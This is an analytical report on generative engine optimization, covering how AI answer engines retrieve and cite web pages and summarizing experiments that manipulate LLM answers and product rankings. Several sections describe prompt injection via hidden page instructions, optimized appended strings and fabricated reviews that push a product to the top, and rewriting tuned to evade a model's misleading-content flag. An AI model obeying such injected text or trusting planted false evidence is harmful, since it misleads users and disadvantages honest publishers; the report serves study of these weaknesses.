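# How manipulated web pages change what AI answer engines say, and what this means for sources and publishers

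## How an AI answer engine turns web pages into an answer

An AI answer engine searches the web in response to a question and writes one answer from the pages it finds, usually with links to some of them. ChatGPT search, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews (the summaries on its results page) all work this way. The pages come from manufacturers, newspapers, hobbyists and forum users. Anyone who can change those pages has some chance of changing the answer, and companies now pay specialist firms to try. The size of that chance depends on the steps between the question and the answer.

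An engine can use a page for a citation or a mention, which are easy to confuse. A citation is a link in the answer to a page, whether or not the page supports the statement beside the link. A mention is a name or claim that appears in the answer's text, with or without a link. A company may want either, and an answer can include one without the other.

### From the question to the answer

Suppose someone asks an engine, "Which antivirus should I buy?" The engine is built around a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from a vast body of existing text. The model can answer from that training alone, and sometimes does. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (2025) reports that 15.6% of responses involved no visit to any website, even with search mode on. A page that an antivirus maker published that week could not affect an answer produced this way.

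When the engine does search, it typically rewrites the question first. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target the protein CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025", review the results, and then send a narrower search about one compound. It can also use the user's approximate location and facts it has stored about the user in the search. Google calls its version of this step "query fan-out". Given a question about a weedy lawn, the model generates several related searches at once, on herbicides, removal without chemicals, and prevention. The antivirus question might become searches for laboratory tests, prices, and this year's rankings.

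Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations*, observed this step. They sent 651 questions about home internet service in the United States to the models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's AI assistant, through the companies' programming interfaces, and logged the searches. ChatGPT wrote about four searches per question. It kept 43% of the question's words, and in 28% of its searches it added a brand that the user had not named. When the researchers repeated a question on the same day, the two sets of searches overlapped by only 2.7%. The ChatGPT model was a small one, GPT-5.4 nano, and the consumer app may search differently. A page's author, such as an antivirus maker, can guess what buyers ask and write a title and a paragraph that answer it, but cannot see the searches, which change from one answer to the next.

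In the next step, retrieval, the searches return candidate pages before the engine writes anything. A page's author controls whether the page can be a candidate. For its AI features, Google requires that a page be in its index and eligible to appear in search results with a snippet (a short extract), and that the site's settings include it in those features. OpenAI asks site owners to allow its crawler, the program that collects pages for its search, but does not guarantee placement. The author does not control the order in which candidate pages come back. Chen and Koudas found that similarity in meaning between a page and the engine's searches predicted ChatGPT's order better than shared words did, but neither predicted much of it. The rest depends on signals that outsiders cannot observe.

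Retrieval matters so much because a page that the searches don't return gets no link, however persuasive its text. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. All 22,315 links that Chen and Koudas checked led to pages that ChatGPT's own searches had returned.

Retrieval does not always deliver a whole page. OpenAI's developer documentation lists searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions. Only reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, support the last two. If a model receives only extracts, a correction or a disclosure of payment further down the page might not reach it.

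The engine then selects which pages to cite. ChatGPT cited 43.8% of the pages that its search ranked first and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. Part of this advantage comes from position rather than quality. When Chen and Koudas gave ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in rotated order, it cited a given source in 60% of answers when that source came first and in 43% when it came last. Gemini's model showed no such difference.

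The model writes its answer by combining the retrieved text with what it retained from training. In 46% of ChatGPT's unprompted brand mentions, no cited page named the brand. A famous antivirus product could therefore appear in an answer even if no retrieved page names it, while an obscure one depends much more on the search results. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, by swapping the names of two products or firms throughout the retrieved extracts and asking for the ranking again. Entries moved by an average of 2.6 places when the names were well known and 4.6 when they were not. This result needs some caution, because shuffling the extracts without changing their wording moved entries almost as far (2.3 and 4.2 places). Rankings of little-known names are therefore unstable as well as open to influence. Both properties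 cause the most trouble in a data void, a search topic with little or no reliable material.

Finally, the engine adds links, which are an incomplete record of what it used. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* found no citations in 30% of responses, about twice the share for which the engine had visited no website. Site owners can now see which of their pages Microsoft's AI answers cite, and how that changes over time, with a tool described in *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview*, but citation counts do not explain why a page lost its place to another.

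### What the reader of a ranked list can see

On a conventional results page, the antivirus shopper would find a manufacturer's site, a magazine's comparative test, a forum thread and some labelled advertisements, and compare them. The shopper could notice an unfamiliar domain in fourth place and skip it. In a written answer, a claim from that domain appears in the same prose as a claim from a testing laboratory. The shopper can still check the cited sources, but *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) points out that reading them takes time and effort, and that the links give little indication of what evidence the sources contain.

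Labels are also easier to lose. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that promotion can now reach the reader inside reviews and forum posts that the engine treats as evidence, with no "sponsored" mark on the answer. To the objection that citations make an answer as open to challenge as any list of search results, the paper replies that citations reveal only the sources that were selected, and that readers cannot contest a page's absence without knowing that the engine considered it. The reply is sound but somewhat overstates the contrast, since a ranked list also leaves out most of the web, and ChatGPT's "Sources" button, where it is available, lists other relevant links besides the cited ones. Still, the reader of a ranked list can carry on to lower-ranked results and see which pages compete for the top place. Google's users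 can still get such a list. According to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, they cannot turn the Overviews off, but a "Web" filter on the results page leaves only text links.

For shopping questions, AI systems mostly cite different websites from the ones in Google's top results. Chen, Wang and colleagues gave Google and four AI systems 1,000 requests for rankings, such as the most reliable smartphones. Of the domains that appeared in either an AI system's citations or Google's top ten, the average share that appeared in both ranged from 4.0% for GPT-4o to 15.2% for Perplexity.

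### Generative engine optimization and search engine optimization

Search engine optimization (SEO) is the older practice of raising a page's position in ranked search results through its wording, links from other sites, technical condition and quality. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is writing or placing web content so that answer engines use, cite or recommend it. The goal of SEO is a high ranking that brings clicks, whereas the goal of GEO is a place in the answer, which may be valuable even if nobody clicks.

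Wen and colleagues divide the work of GEO into two jobs and write the point where they meet roughly as follows:

C(q) ⊆ Top-k(q; D ∪ {b, c})

Here q is the user's question, D is the set of pages that would be available without the optimizer's additions, and C(q) is the material the model receives, drawn from the k best matches. The optimizer adds two kinds of text. It chooses b to maximise average similarity to the questions people are likely to ask, so that retrieval returns it. It chooses c to maximise the average gain in exposure by changing how the answer describes or ranks the product once the model has the text. Because only the k best matches are kept, a slight rise in a page's score can move it into that set and allow it to influence the answer when it previously had no effect.

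Wen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of questions and paraphrases, and Google's Gemini models changed the domains they cited for every pair. Some of that change may be ordinary variation between runs, since Chen and Koudas found that the pages ChatGPT cited on two runs of the same question overlapped by only 15%.

Most academic experiments assume that the page has already been retrieved and test only c. Commercial GEO firms cannot assume this, so they also work on b and spread posts across the sites that engines often cite.

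Whether GEO is separate from SEO is disputed. In a guide for website owners announced in May, Google (2026) says that SEO remains the foundation because its AI features draw on its ordinary ranking systems. It says owners don't need to create special files for AI systems, break text into small pieces or rewrite it for machines. Chen and Koudas's results are hard to reconcile with this as a general rule. Google's top 50 results for the engines' own searches did not include 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved or 93% of the pages Gemini cited, even though Gemini was using Google Search. The two positions are compatible because Google's advice covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search feature, whereas Chen and Koudas queried Gemini through its programming interface. Google also has an interest in discouraging attempts to game its results. At least for ChatGPT, a good Google rank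 is a poor guide to whether the engine will retrieve a page.

### Four acts that often go under one name

An antivirus maker that wants to appear in an AI engine's answer could do several quite different things, and commentators often call all of them "manipulating AI search".

The maker could write more clearly and stay honest by stating the price, naming the systems the product supports, and linking to a laboratory's actual results. This helps both the engine and the buyer. Wen and colleagues call such actors benign because they keep their claims true and checkable.

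The maker could instead publish false evidence that looks ordinary, such as a detection rate that no laboratory measured or an endorsement that nobody gave. Such a page contains no commands or hidden text, so a filter that searches for those will miss it. The model can then judge the claim only by its wording and any other sources it retrieved.

A page's author can also add a hidden instruction for the model to recommend the product, often where human visitors will not notice it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It works only if the model treats part of a web page as a command, whereas false evidence can mislead a model that is weighing evidence as intended.

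The maker, or a firm it hires, can plant text on other people's sites by posting on a forum, a question-and-answer site or an online encyclopedia. Such user-generated content (UGC), which ordinary account holders can write, is attractive because engines already cite many of these sites. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe a "citation-governance gap", in which the engine treats a domain as a source but a different company decides who may post there. Of the 22 publishing platforms they tested, all connected with frequently cited domains, 15 had low or medium barriers both to opening an account and to posting. Posting this way requires no access to the model or the search index.

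These acts can overlap. An invented forum review is both false evidence and planted text, while a satisfied customer's post under a real name is neither. Where reliability is concerned, manipulation means GEO that misleads through false claims, hidden instructions, or disguised authorship or payment. The hardest cases are accurate posts by writers who conceal that the product's maker paid them. Wen and colleagues observe that filtering out false or malicious text does not reveal a commercial tie behind a true statement.

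Altering a model's training data changes what the model retains, but this can take effect only when a developer trains a model on the altered text, whereas an edited page can affect an answer as soon as a search returns it. The *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the final decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) on Google's use of publishers' content, also distinguishes training from "grounding", the use of retrieved pages to support a particular answer. What a model retains is nevertheless linked to what it searches for. In Chen and Koudas's data, ChatGPT included a brand in its searches in 67% of cases when its model already associated the brand with the question, and in 11% otherwise. They suggest that changing those associations might change retrieval, but present this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested by intervention.

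### The exchange of content for visits

The evidential layer is the body of web pages that answer engines draw on as evidence. These pages cost money to produce. A magazine that compares antivirus programs, for example, has to buy licences, run tests and employ writers. For most of the web's history, search engines helped such publishers recover the cost. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day* (2025) says that publishers let Google copy their pages in return for visitors, from whom they could earn money through advertising or subscriptions, though some publishers only wanted readers. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has a stake in the matter, since it announced in the same text that it would block AI crawlers by default unless they paid and would build a marketplace for content. But the CMA's consultation on the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) gives much the same account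 of the exchange. Using data from 13 respondents, the CMA calculated that Google Search and Google's Discover feed together supplied 37% of news and press publishers' online referrals, more than all other outside sources combined.

When an engine answers on the results page, it can use a publisher's page without sending the publisher a visitor. The engine takes its ranking of antivirus programs from the magazine's page, but a shopper who reads the ranking in the answer may not need to open that page. If the shopper opens no link, the search is called a zero-click search. The CMA found that publishers faced falling referrals and had no realistic option but to let Google crawl their pages, given its position in search.

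Losing visits hurts some web publishers more than others. An antivirus maker gains when the answer recommends its product, even if the shopper never visits its site, and it can count the cost of its pages as marketing. The magazine that tested the product earns from visits, so it loses income when shoppers don't visit.

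## Laboratory experiments that rewrite a page among fixed sources

An engine's answer depends on the searches it sends, the pages that come back, their order and their wording. A researcher can isolate the effect of wording by holding the rest constant. The researcher has a language model answer a question from a small set of pages, then rewrites one page and runs the model again with the other pages unchanged. If the rewritten page then takes up more of the answer or appears earlier in it, the new wording is the most likely cause. Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023) used this design on a large scale in *GEO*, which gave generative engine optimization its name. The paper appeared at a conference in 2024, and later researchers have reused its questions, rewriting methods and measure of visibility.

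### The 2023 benchmark

Aggarwal and colleagues gathered 10,000 questions from nine sources, including real searches on Bing and Google, essay questions from All Souls College, Oxford, and questions that GPT-4 wrote. They stored the text of Google's top five results for each question. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, then used the five stored pages to answer each of 1,000 test questions. For each question, the researchers picked one page at random and had a language model rewrite it separately in each of nine ways.

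Five of the rewrites changed only the presentation: a more authoritative tone, simpler language, smoother prose, rarer words, or more technical terms. The other four added references, quotations, statistics, or keywords from the question. A statistic needs a source, but in one of the paper's examples, the rewrite of an article about robots at work adds an unsourced claim that their involvement had risen 70% in a decade. If nobody measured that rise, the rewrite has added false evidence. The experiment does not measure the gains from true and invented additions separately.

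A ranked list gives each page one position, but a written answer can cite a page in several places and at different lengths. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore scored a page by the number of words in the sentences that cite it, and gave earlier sentences more weight. They call this the position-adjusted word count:

Imp(c, r) = [ Σ |s| · e^(−pos(s)/|S|), over the sentences s that cite c ] ÷ [ Σ |s|, over all sentences s in r ]

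Here r is the answer, c is the cited page, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and pos(s) is the sentence's position. The paper does not define |S| beside the formula, but it is presumably the number of sentences in the answer. If a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally. The researchers then rescale the scores so that they add up to 100% across all the cited pages.

Suppose an answer about antivirus programs has three sentences of 20 words each. The first cites a magazine, the second a forum and the third a manufacturer. The weights are e^(−1/3) = 0.717, e^(−2/3) = 0.513 and e^(−1) = 0.368. Multiplying each by 20 and dividing by the answer's 60 words gives 0.239 for the magazine, 0.171 for the forum and 0.123 for the manufacturer. These add up to 0.533, so the manufacturer's share is 0.123 ÷ 0.533, or 23.0%.

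Now the manufacturer rewrites its page, and the model cites it in the second sentence and the forum in the third, with all lengths unchanged. The manufacturer's share becomes 0.171 ÷ 0.533, or 32.1%, a relative gain of 40%. If the manufacturer's sentence had instead stayed last but grown from 20 words to 32, its share would have been almost the same, at 32.4%. The score therefore doesn't show whether a source was cited earlier or given a longer passage, which matters a good deal when other researchers use other measures.

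In the experiment, an unedited page had an average share of 19.3%, close to an even split among five pages. Adding quotations raised this to 27.2%, a relative gain of 41% and the basis for the paper's claim that GEO can raise visibility "by up to 40%". Statistics raised the share to 25.2%, smoother prose to 24.7% and references to 24.6%. An authoritative tone raised it to only 21.3%, and stuffing the page with keywords, an old SEO trick, lowered it to 17.7%. Aggarwal and colleagues also tested some of the rewrites on Perplexity, where quotations raised the share from 24.1% to 29.1%.

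The paper's most hopeful result is for pages low in Google's ranking. When the researchers added references to all five pages at once, the fifth-ranked page gained 115.1% in visibility and the first-ranked page lost 30.3%. Adding quotations or statistics produced a similar pattern. Aggarwal and colleagues concluded that GEO could help small creators compete with large corporations. However, each percentage is relative to the page's own starting share. A page that rises from 5% of an answer to 10% gains 100%, while a page that falls by the same five points, from 35% to 30%, loses only 14%. The effect also depended on adding material. Making the prose smoother, which takes a small creator little effort, raised the fifth page's visibility by just 2.2%.

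### Later designs

Later researchers kept the fixed set of sources but changed the material, the models and the score. Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) studied shopping in *E-GEO*, as did Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. In *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively*, Wu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tried to learn what each engine favours instead of guessing. In *C-SEO Bench*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing methods work.

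| Study | Test material | Models that answer or rank | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggarwal and colleagues | 1,000 questions, five web pages each | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Share of the answer |
| Bagga and colleagues | 2,000 shopping requests, ten listings each | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 4 Maverick | Places gained in the ranking |
| Jin and colleagues | 3,000 products, ten listings each | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4, Grok 3 | How often the target reaches the top |
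| Wu and colleagues | 2,416 questions in three sets, five web pages each | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku | Share of the answer, and the answer's quality |
| Puerto and colleagues | About 1,900 questions in six domains, mostly five to ten documents each | GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Order in which the answer cites documents |

### Text appended to a product listing

The work on shopping began with Kumar and Lakkaraju's *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility* (2024), which added a string of text to a product's otherwise unchanged description. A computer search chose the string to make the model begin its answer with that product. The search needs access to the model's internals, which a seller would not have for ChatGPT or Gemini. The evidence was also thin because, as Puerto and colleagues point out, the experiment used ten fictitious coffee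 machines and promoted two of them.

Jin and colleagues developed CORE, a method that needs no access to the target model's internals and observes only its rankings. A language model drafts text in favour of a product, and the researchers append it to the product's listing. The target model then ranks ten products, and an optimizer revises the draft until the ranking is close to the desired one. The draft is either a chain of reasoning that compares the products or a review in which a supposed buyer describes choosing this product over the alternatives.

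The products came from 15 categories on Amazon, and the target was always the last of the ten listings. Without added text, no target reached the top five, because the models largely kept the order in which they received the listings. With the most effective kind of text, the target reached first place in 80.3% of cases and the top five in 91.4%. Jin and colleagues also tested Kumar and Lakkaraju's approach in one category, home and kitchen goods. They generated the strings on a small open model and used them on the four commercial models, where the last product rose to first place in 30% to 34% of cases.

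When 20 people judged samples of the texts, they identified 98.5% of CORE's own optimized strings as manipulated. They also flagged 62.1% of the reasoning texts but only 18.4% of the reviews, compared with 12.0% of untouched listings. The reviews are false evidence because they describe purchases that never took place, yet they were effective and hard for people to detect.

CORE's setting nevertheless favors the manipulator. The optimizer is given the question and the list of rivals, and can query the target model repeatedly. A real seller has to write one listing for questions that nobody has asked yet. There is also a commercial interest, since the project page at the University of Illinois links to TopCited.AI, a GEO platform that grew out of the same laboratory's work.

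### Rewriting a listing without seeing the question

Bagga and colleagues tested conditions closer to those an ordinary seller faces. They collected 13,746 requests from r/BuyItForLife, a Reddit forum about durable goods, and paired each with ten Amazon listings. For each test request, they picked one listing at random and had a language model rewrite it without seeing the request. Another model then ranked all ten listings again, and the score was the number of places the rewritten listing rose. A randomly chosen listing starts, on average, halfway down the list, so even a perfect method could gain an average of only about four and a half places.

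The actual gains were much smaller. The researchers first asked several models, in one sentence, to improve the description so that a language model would rank it higher. Across the five ranking models, listings rewritten by GPT-5 rose by an average of 0.56 places and those rewritten by Claude by 0.57, while those rewritten by GPT-4o mini fell by 0.36.

The researchers then had GPT-4.1 follow 15 more specific instructions, many of them based on common GEO advice. Eleven did worse than the one-sentence request to the same model. An authoritative tone, one of Aggarwal and colleagues' nine methods, lowered a listing by 1.40 places when GPT-5 ranked the listings. Advertising language lowered it by between 1.2 and 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model. Adding a list of frequently asked questions did slightly better than the one-sentence request, though its average gain was only 0.05 of a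 place.

Improving the instructions automatically worked better. A model read the ranking results, revised the instruction, and repeated the process. This raised the score in 63 of the 75 combinations of instruction and ranking model, but much of the gain undid harm caused by the original instruction. The process did not use GPT-5, and when GPT-5 did the ranking, only four of the 15 improved instructions produced listings that ranked higher than the sellers' own text, by at most 0.11 of a place. Across all five ranking models, the best improved instruction gained an average of 0.29 places, about half the gain when GPT-5 rewrote the listings with one sentence of guidance. In this setting, the choice of rewriting model mattered more than how well the instruction was written.

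The improved instructions also became more alike, despite starting from very different advice. They called for text that matched what buyers were likely to want, used relevant keywords, was easy to scan, and kept to the facts. Three volunteers compared 100 rewrites produced with one of these instructions to the original listings and rated their faithfulness 91.1 out of 100 on average.

Bagga and colleagues take this as a sign that models reward better content rather than manipulation. To test the idea, they told the ranking models to demote misleading descriptions and list them as questionable, then tried 14 dishonest rewriting styles. The styles that the models flagged more often tended to do worse in the ranking. Extreme superlatives, for example, were flagged every time and lowered listings by 4.14 places with GPT-5. An optimizer then revised the rewriting instruction behind the superlatives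 to evade the flag. The listings gained 0.52 places, but by then the instruction had drifted towards neutral, factual prose.

This is good evidence that the models penalised an exaggerated tone. It is weaker evidence that they penalised false claims, because they had no independent record to check claims against, and a false battery life stated soberly looks much like a true one. CORE's reviews were also false, and they worked, although Jin and colleagues' main experiment did not include a warning of this kind.

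### Learning what an engine favours

Wu and colleagues built AutoGEO, which derives its writing advice from the engine's own answers, whereas the methods described so far start from somebody's idea of good writing. For each training question, the system finds the two source pages with the largest difference in visibility. A language model explains what distinguishes them, and further steps condense thousands of these explanations into a short set of rules. The rules include covering a topic comprehensively and giving step-by-step guidance. A large model then rewrites pages according to the rules. The researchers also trained a small model to do the rewriting at less than 1% of the cost.

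The rules differed more between subjects than between engines. For the same research questions, the rules for Gemini, GPT and Claude overlapped by 79% to 84%. For Gemini, the rules for shopping questions overlapped by only 35% to 40% with the rules for the two more general question sets. A publisher could therefore use much the same advice for several engines, but advice for one subject may not suit another.

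AutoGEO had large effects on the measure that Aggarwal and colleagues introduced. With Gemini, the large model's rewrites raised a page's share of the answer from 20.2% to 43.8% on research questions, from 19.4% to 34.9% on the 2023 benchmark's questions, and from 18.3% to 34.1% on shopping questions. These are gains of between 80% and 117% over the unedited page. The paper's headline figure, an average improvement of 35.99%, is lower because it has a different baseline. Averaging the large and small models' gains over the best earlier method, which made the prose smoother, reproduces that figure.

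Wu and colleagues also checked whether the answers stayed useful, which the earlier work had largely ignored. For the research questions, they used reference answers to measure what share of the important points each new answer contained. With Gemini, this share rose slightly, from 40.3% to 42.4%, and scores for clarity and insight rose too. The results mostly support their conclusion that AutoGEO preserves the engine's usefulness, except that with Claude, the answers became less faithful to their sources on one of the two measures used. That measure, precision, fell from 96.5% to 85.0% on the research questions and from 83.5% to 78.8% on the 2023 benchmark's questions. A page can gain visibility while the answer becomes less faithful, even when the rewriter doesn't intend to deceive.

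The researchers compared AutoGEO, which rewrites a page in ordinary-looking prose, with two attacks that insert instructions to the model into the page, following earlier work by Nestaas and colleagues. When the model already had the page as a source, the attacks raised the page's share to about 31%, compared with 43.8% for AutoGEO. The attacks also slightly reduced the answers' insight and clarity.

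### A benchmark in which most methods fail

Puerto and colleagues judged such rewrites far less favourably. They tested most of Aggarwal and colleagues' rewrites and added two of their own. One combined the separate rewrites into a single general improvement, and the other placed a short summary at the top of the page to guide the model. The questions covered retail products, video games, books, general web queries, news and debates. They scored each rewrite by how much earlier the answer cited the rewritten document.

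The researchers counted a statistically significant improvement in only three of 54 combinations of method and subject with GPT-4o mini. All three involved their own additions and were in product recommendation. The best was the summary in the retail domain, which raised documents by an average of 0.36 places; 61.0% of documents stayed where they were, 26.2% rose and 12.8% fell. No method produced a significant improvement in answering questions, and none did so with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

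Some rewrites appear to have lowered a document's position. With GPT-4o mini, adding statistics moved documents down by an average of 0.80 places in debates and 0.53 in web questions. With Haiku, every rewrite lowered the average position of retail products. Puerto and colleagues tested only for improvements, so they did not establish whether these drops were statistically significant.

The order of the documents in the model's input had a much larger effect than rewriting. Moving a retail listing to the top, without changing its text, brought its citation forward by 2.77 places, nearly eight times the gain from the best rewrite. For news, the gain was 0.70 places, and no rewrite produced any gain. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional SEO remains essential, because a better position in the search results can lead to a better position in the model's input. The comparison is a little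 unfair to rewriting, since authors can change a page's text but don't directly control its position. Still, the result agrees with Jin and colleagues' finding that the last of ten listings almost never rose without help.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies score a rewrite. In the worked example above, the manufacturer gained 40% in share either by moving up one sentence or by having a longer sentence in the same place. Puerto and colleagues' score would count the first change as a gain of one place and the second as no gain. A rewrite that gives the model more to quote could therefore look effective in one study but not in the other.

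Puerto and colleagues go too far in a related argument, which is that the two papers agree because Aggarwal and colleagues' own results decline once the score takes position into account. For added quotations, the score is 27.8 by plain word count and 27.2 on the position-adjusted measure, but both are far above the unedited page's score of about 19. The old results therefore do show a gain, though in a quantity that differs from citation order.

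Newer models explain another part of the gap with *C-SEO Bench*. Wu and colleagues repeated the 2023 rewrites with the same questions and score, but used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write the answers and a different collection of web pages. The relative gain from quotations fell from 41% to 19%, from statistics from 31% to 2%, and from smoother prose from 28% to 22%. Since the effects shrank but did not disappear when the score stayed the same, the change of score probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. Newer models are not always harder to influence, however. CORE achieved some of its highest success rates on Claude 4. A result for one model is also a poor guide to another of the same generation. In Bagga and colleagues' experiment, the penalty for an authoritative tone ranged from 0.07 places with Llama 4 Maverick to 1.40 with GPT-5.

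The experiments' starting positions differ too. CORE always promotes the last of ten listings, which has the most room to rise, and counts how often it reaches the top. Bagga and colleagues average over listings from every position, including those that start first and can only fall. An 80% success rate and a gain of half a place therefore measure different things and can't be converted into each other.

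Most of these experiments also let only one author optimize. Puerto and colleagues varied the number from one document to all ten, and found that the average benefit shrank steadily towards zero. This is partly arithmetic, because when ten documents compete for ten places, one can rise only if another falls, so the average change across all ten must be close to zero. An individual author's result can't be predicted from that average. Jin and colleagues added a different kind of text to each of three competing products and varied the products' order. The product with the review won 71% to 75% of the time when it was listed first, but only 27% to 32% when the product with the reasoning text was listed first. When rivals also have good material, the order of the input again decides much of the outcome. How competing authors and engines might respond to one another over time is a question for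 economic models.

Finally, the studies allow different amounts of editing. *Humanity's Last Choice* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) centres its proposal for a common evaluation standard on this problem. It notes that a method that may rewrite a whole page has an advantage over one that may only append a short string, so a higher score could come from a better algorithm or simply from more freedom. The paper proposes describing every edit by the part of the source that changes (such as its wording, claims or structure), the operation (such as inserting, deleting or reordering), and the cue that the edit is meant to strengthen (such as authority or prominence). For example, moving a test result to the top of a page changes the structure by reordering and is meant to increase prominence.

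They write the optimizer's task as

r* ∈ arg max J_M(q, r(x)), subject to r(x) ∈ C(x)

where x is the original page, r(x) is the page after the edit r, q is the question, and J_M is the page's expected visibility in the answer of model M. C(x) is the set of edited pages that the rules allow. The studies above differ in nearly every term of this expression. Under the proposed standard, a comparison of two optimizers would hold the questions, the model, the permitted edits and the computing budget constant. Each test would report three results: the gain in visibility, the change in how well the answer serves the user, and the proportion of edits that obeyed the rules.

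The second of these would fill the largest gap, since only Wu and colleagues' experiment measured the quality of the answer at length. The third would expose a rewriter that gains visibility by deleting a caveat it was supposed to keep. The standard is still a proposal with no new experiment behind it, and its authors acknowledge they have not shown that adopting it would improve optimization or the answers people receive. A fixed list of permitted edits could also miss new tactics, so they want to expand the list through numbered versions.

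### The step that these experiments leave out

A common standard alone would not remove the main limitation of this research, which is that researchers give the test page directly to the model and so do not learn whether an engine's searches would have found it. *Humanity's Last Choice* therefore treats pages supplied directly and pages that must pass through retrieval as different test conditions.

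These experiments leave out retrieval, which can matter more than all the effects they measure. Suppose a small antivirus maker's page is retrieved for one question in 20 and fills 20% of the answer each time. Its average share over all the questions is 1%. A rewrite that raises the 20% to 28%, about the best result in the 2023 benchmark, would raise the average to 1.4%. Doubling how often the page is retrieved, while its share of those answers stays at 20%, would raise the average to 2%. Evidence from deployed engines suggests that which pages get cited depends in large part on retrieval.

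Publishing a rewrite could also change whether the engine retrieves the page. The new wording might match the engine's searches better, or it might make the phrase that used to match less prominent. The experiments cannot detect this because they use the same set of sources before and after the edit. CORE's success rate also would not apply if the engine passed on only an extract that left out the added review.

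## Observation of deployed engines: what decides which pages are cited

Chen and Koudas studied engines that run their own searches, so their results include the retrieval step that the laboratory experiments leave out. Over 90 days, they collected 158,099 answers with 468,037 citations. Most of the answers concern home internet service in the United States, where a few large brands dominate. The other 14,850 concern software that helps architecture, engineering and construction firms write proposals, a market of small, little-known vendors. The answers came from GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Perplexity's Sonar. The researchers downloaded the cited pages and measured 14 properties of each, such as its length, its age and how well its title matched the questions. They looked for properties associated with more citations.

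### Comparing pages of the same website

GEO advice often recommends adding a block of frequently asked questions with short answers, but pages with such a block were not cited more than other pages of the same website. In the internet market, they had 3.4% fewer citations, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. When pages were compared across all websites in that market, those with a block had 18.1% more citations. In the proposal-software market, pages with a block had 1.9% fewer citations within the same website and 22.5% more across all websites.

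This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in pooled data disappears or reverses within each group. Suppose that a well-known magazine and a small blog each publish 100 pages about antivirus programs, with these invented numbers:

| Website | Pages with a block | Their average citations | Pages without a block | Their average citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magazine | 80 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
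| Blog | 20 | 4 | 80 | 5 |
| Both together | 100 | 8.8 | 100 | 6.2 |

On each website, pages with a block get one fewer citation than pages without. In the pooled data they get 42% more, because most of them belong to the magazine, which engines cite more often. A consultant who looked only at the pooled data in the bottom row would wrongly recommend adding blocks.

Chen and Koudas avoid this error by giving each website its own baseline. In simplified form, the comparison is

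log(citations of page i on website j) = a_j + b · x_ij + error

where x_ij is the property of interest, such as whether the page has a block, and b is its association with citations. The term a_j absorbs everything that the pages of a website share, including its reputation and size. It can't absorb differences between those pages. If websites tend to put question-and-answer blocks on their dullest support pages, for example, the method could hide a real benefit.

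These are the main results for pages of the same website:

| Property of the page | Internet service | Proposal software |
|---|---|---|
| Title matches the questions (per standard deviation) | +14.1% | +26.4% |
| Best paragraph matches the questions (per standard deviation) | +15.5% | +12.9% |
| Question-and-answer block | −3.4% | −1.9% |
| Structured data | −5.3% | +16.2% |
| Summary box | +6.9% | +8.0% |
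| Named author | −4.6% | +2.0% |

The researchers put each property through five tests, including a correction for testing many properties at once, repeated refitting on resampled data, and a check that the effect kept the same direction in at least four of five versions of the analysis. Only the two kinds of match passed all five tests in both markets. Their effects are moderate. If an average page gets 20 citations in the period, a page whose best paragraph matches the questions one standard deviation better would get about 23.

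A matching paragraph was associated with more citations from all three engines. It can appear early or late on the page. It was in the top quarter for 32% of cited pages and in the bottom quarter for 28%. A matching title was associated with 16.8% more citations from Gemini but no difference for ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas attribute this to ChatGPT rewriting the question before it searches.

The evidence against the other practices is weaker. Structured data, which is code that labels facts such as prices for machines to read, was associated with 16.2% more citations in the proposal-software market. That result passed only two of the five tests, but the comparison in that market covered only 2,477 pages, so it could have missed a real benefit. The researchers also downloaded only pages that an engine had cited at least once, so their comparison shows what is associated with more citations but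 provides little evidence about how a page gets its first citation.

### How much retrieval explains

Together, the measured page properties explained 2.8% of the variation in ChatGPT's citation counts between pages of the same website. To see what retrieval adds, Chen and Koudas used the replay in which they sent the 651 internet questions to the models through programming interfaces, 13 times on 11 days. For ChatGPT, the replay gave them ranked lists of the retrieved pages, and they counted how often each page appeared in these lists and how often it was in the top five. These counts explained 32% of the variation (95% confidence interval 24% to 42%) across 6,178 pages on 362 websites. When the researchers shuffled the counts among pages of the same website, the share fell to 0.05%, so differences between websites do not explain the result.

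Retrieval explained 32% and page properties 2.8%, but ChatGPT cites only pages it has retrieved, so frequent retrieval was almost bound to predict frequent citation. A page's text also helps determine whether it is retrieved. The 2.8% includes whatever the measured properties contribute through retrieval, but Chen and Koudas measured how well pages matched users' questions, whereas ChatGPT looks for pages that match its own searches. The 2.8% may therefore understate how much the text matters, in ways that an author can't easily plan for. In the proposal-software market, retrieval explained 30% and page properties 10.0%, but with only 629 pages, that difference was not statistically significant.

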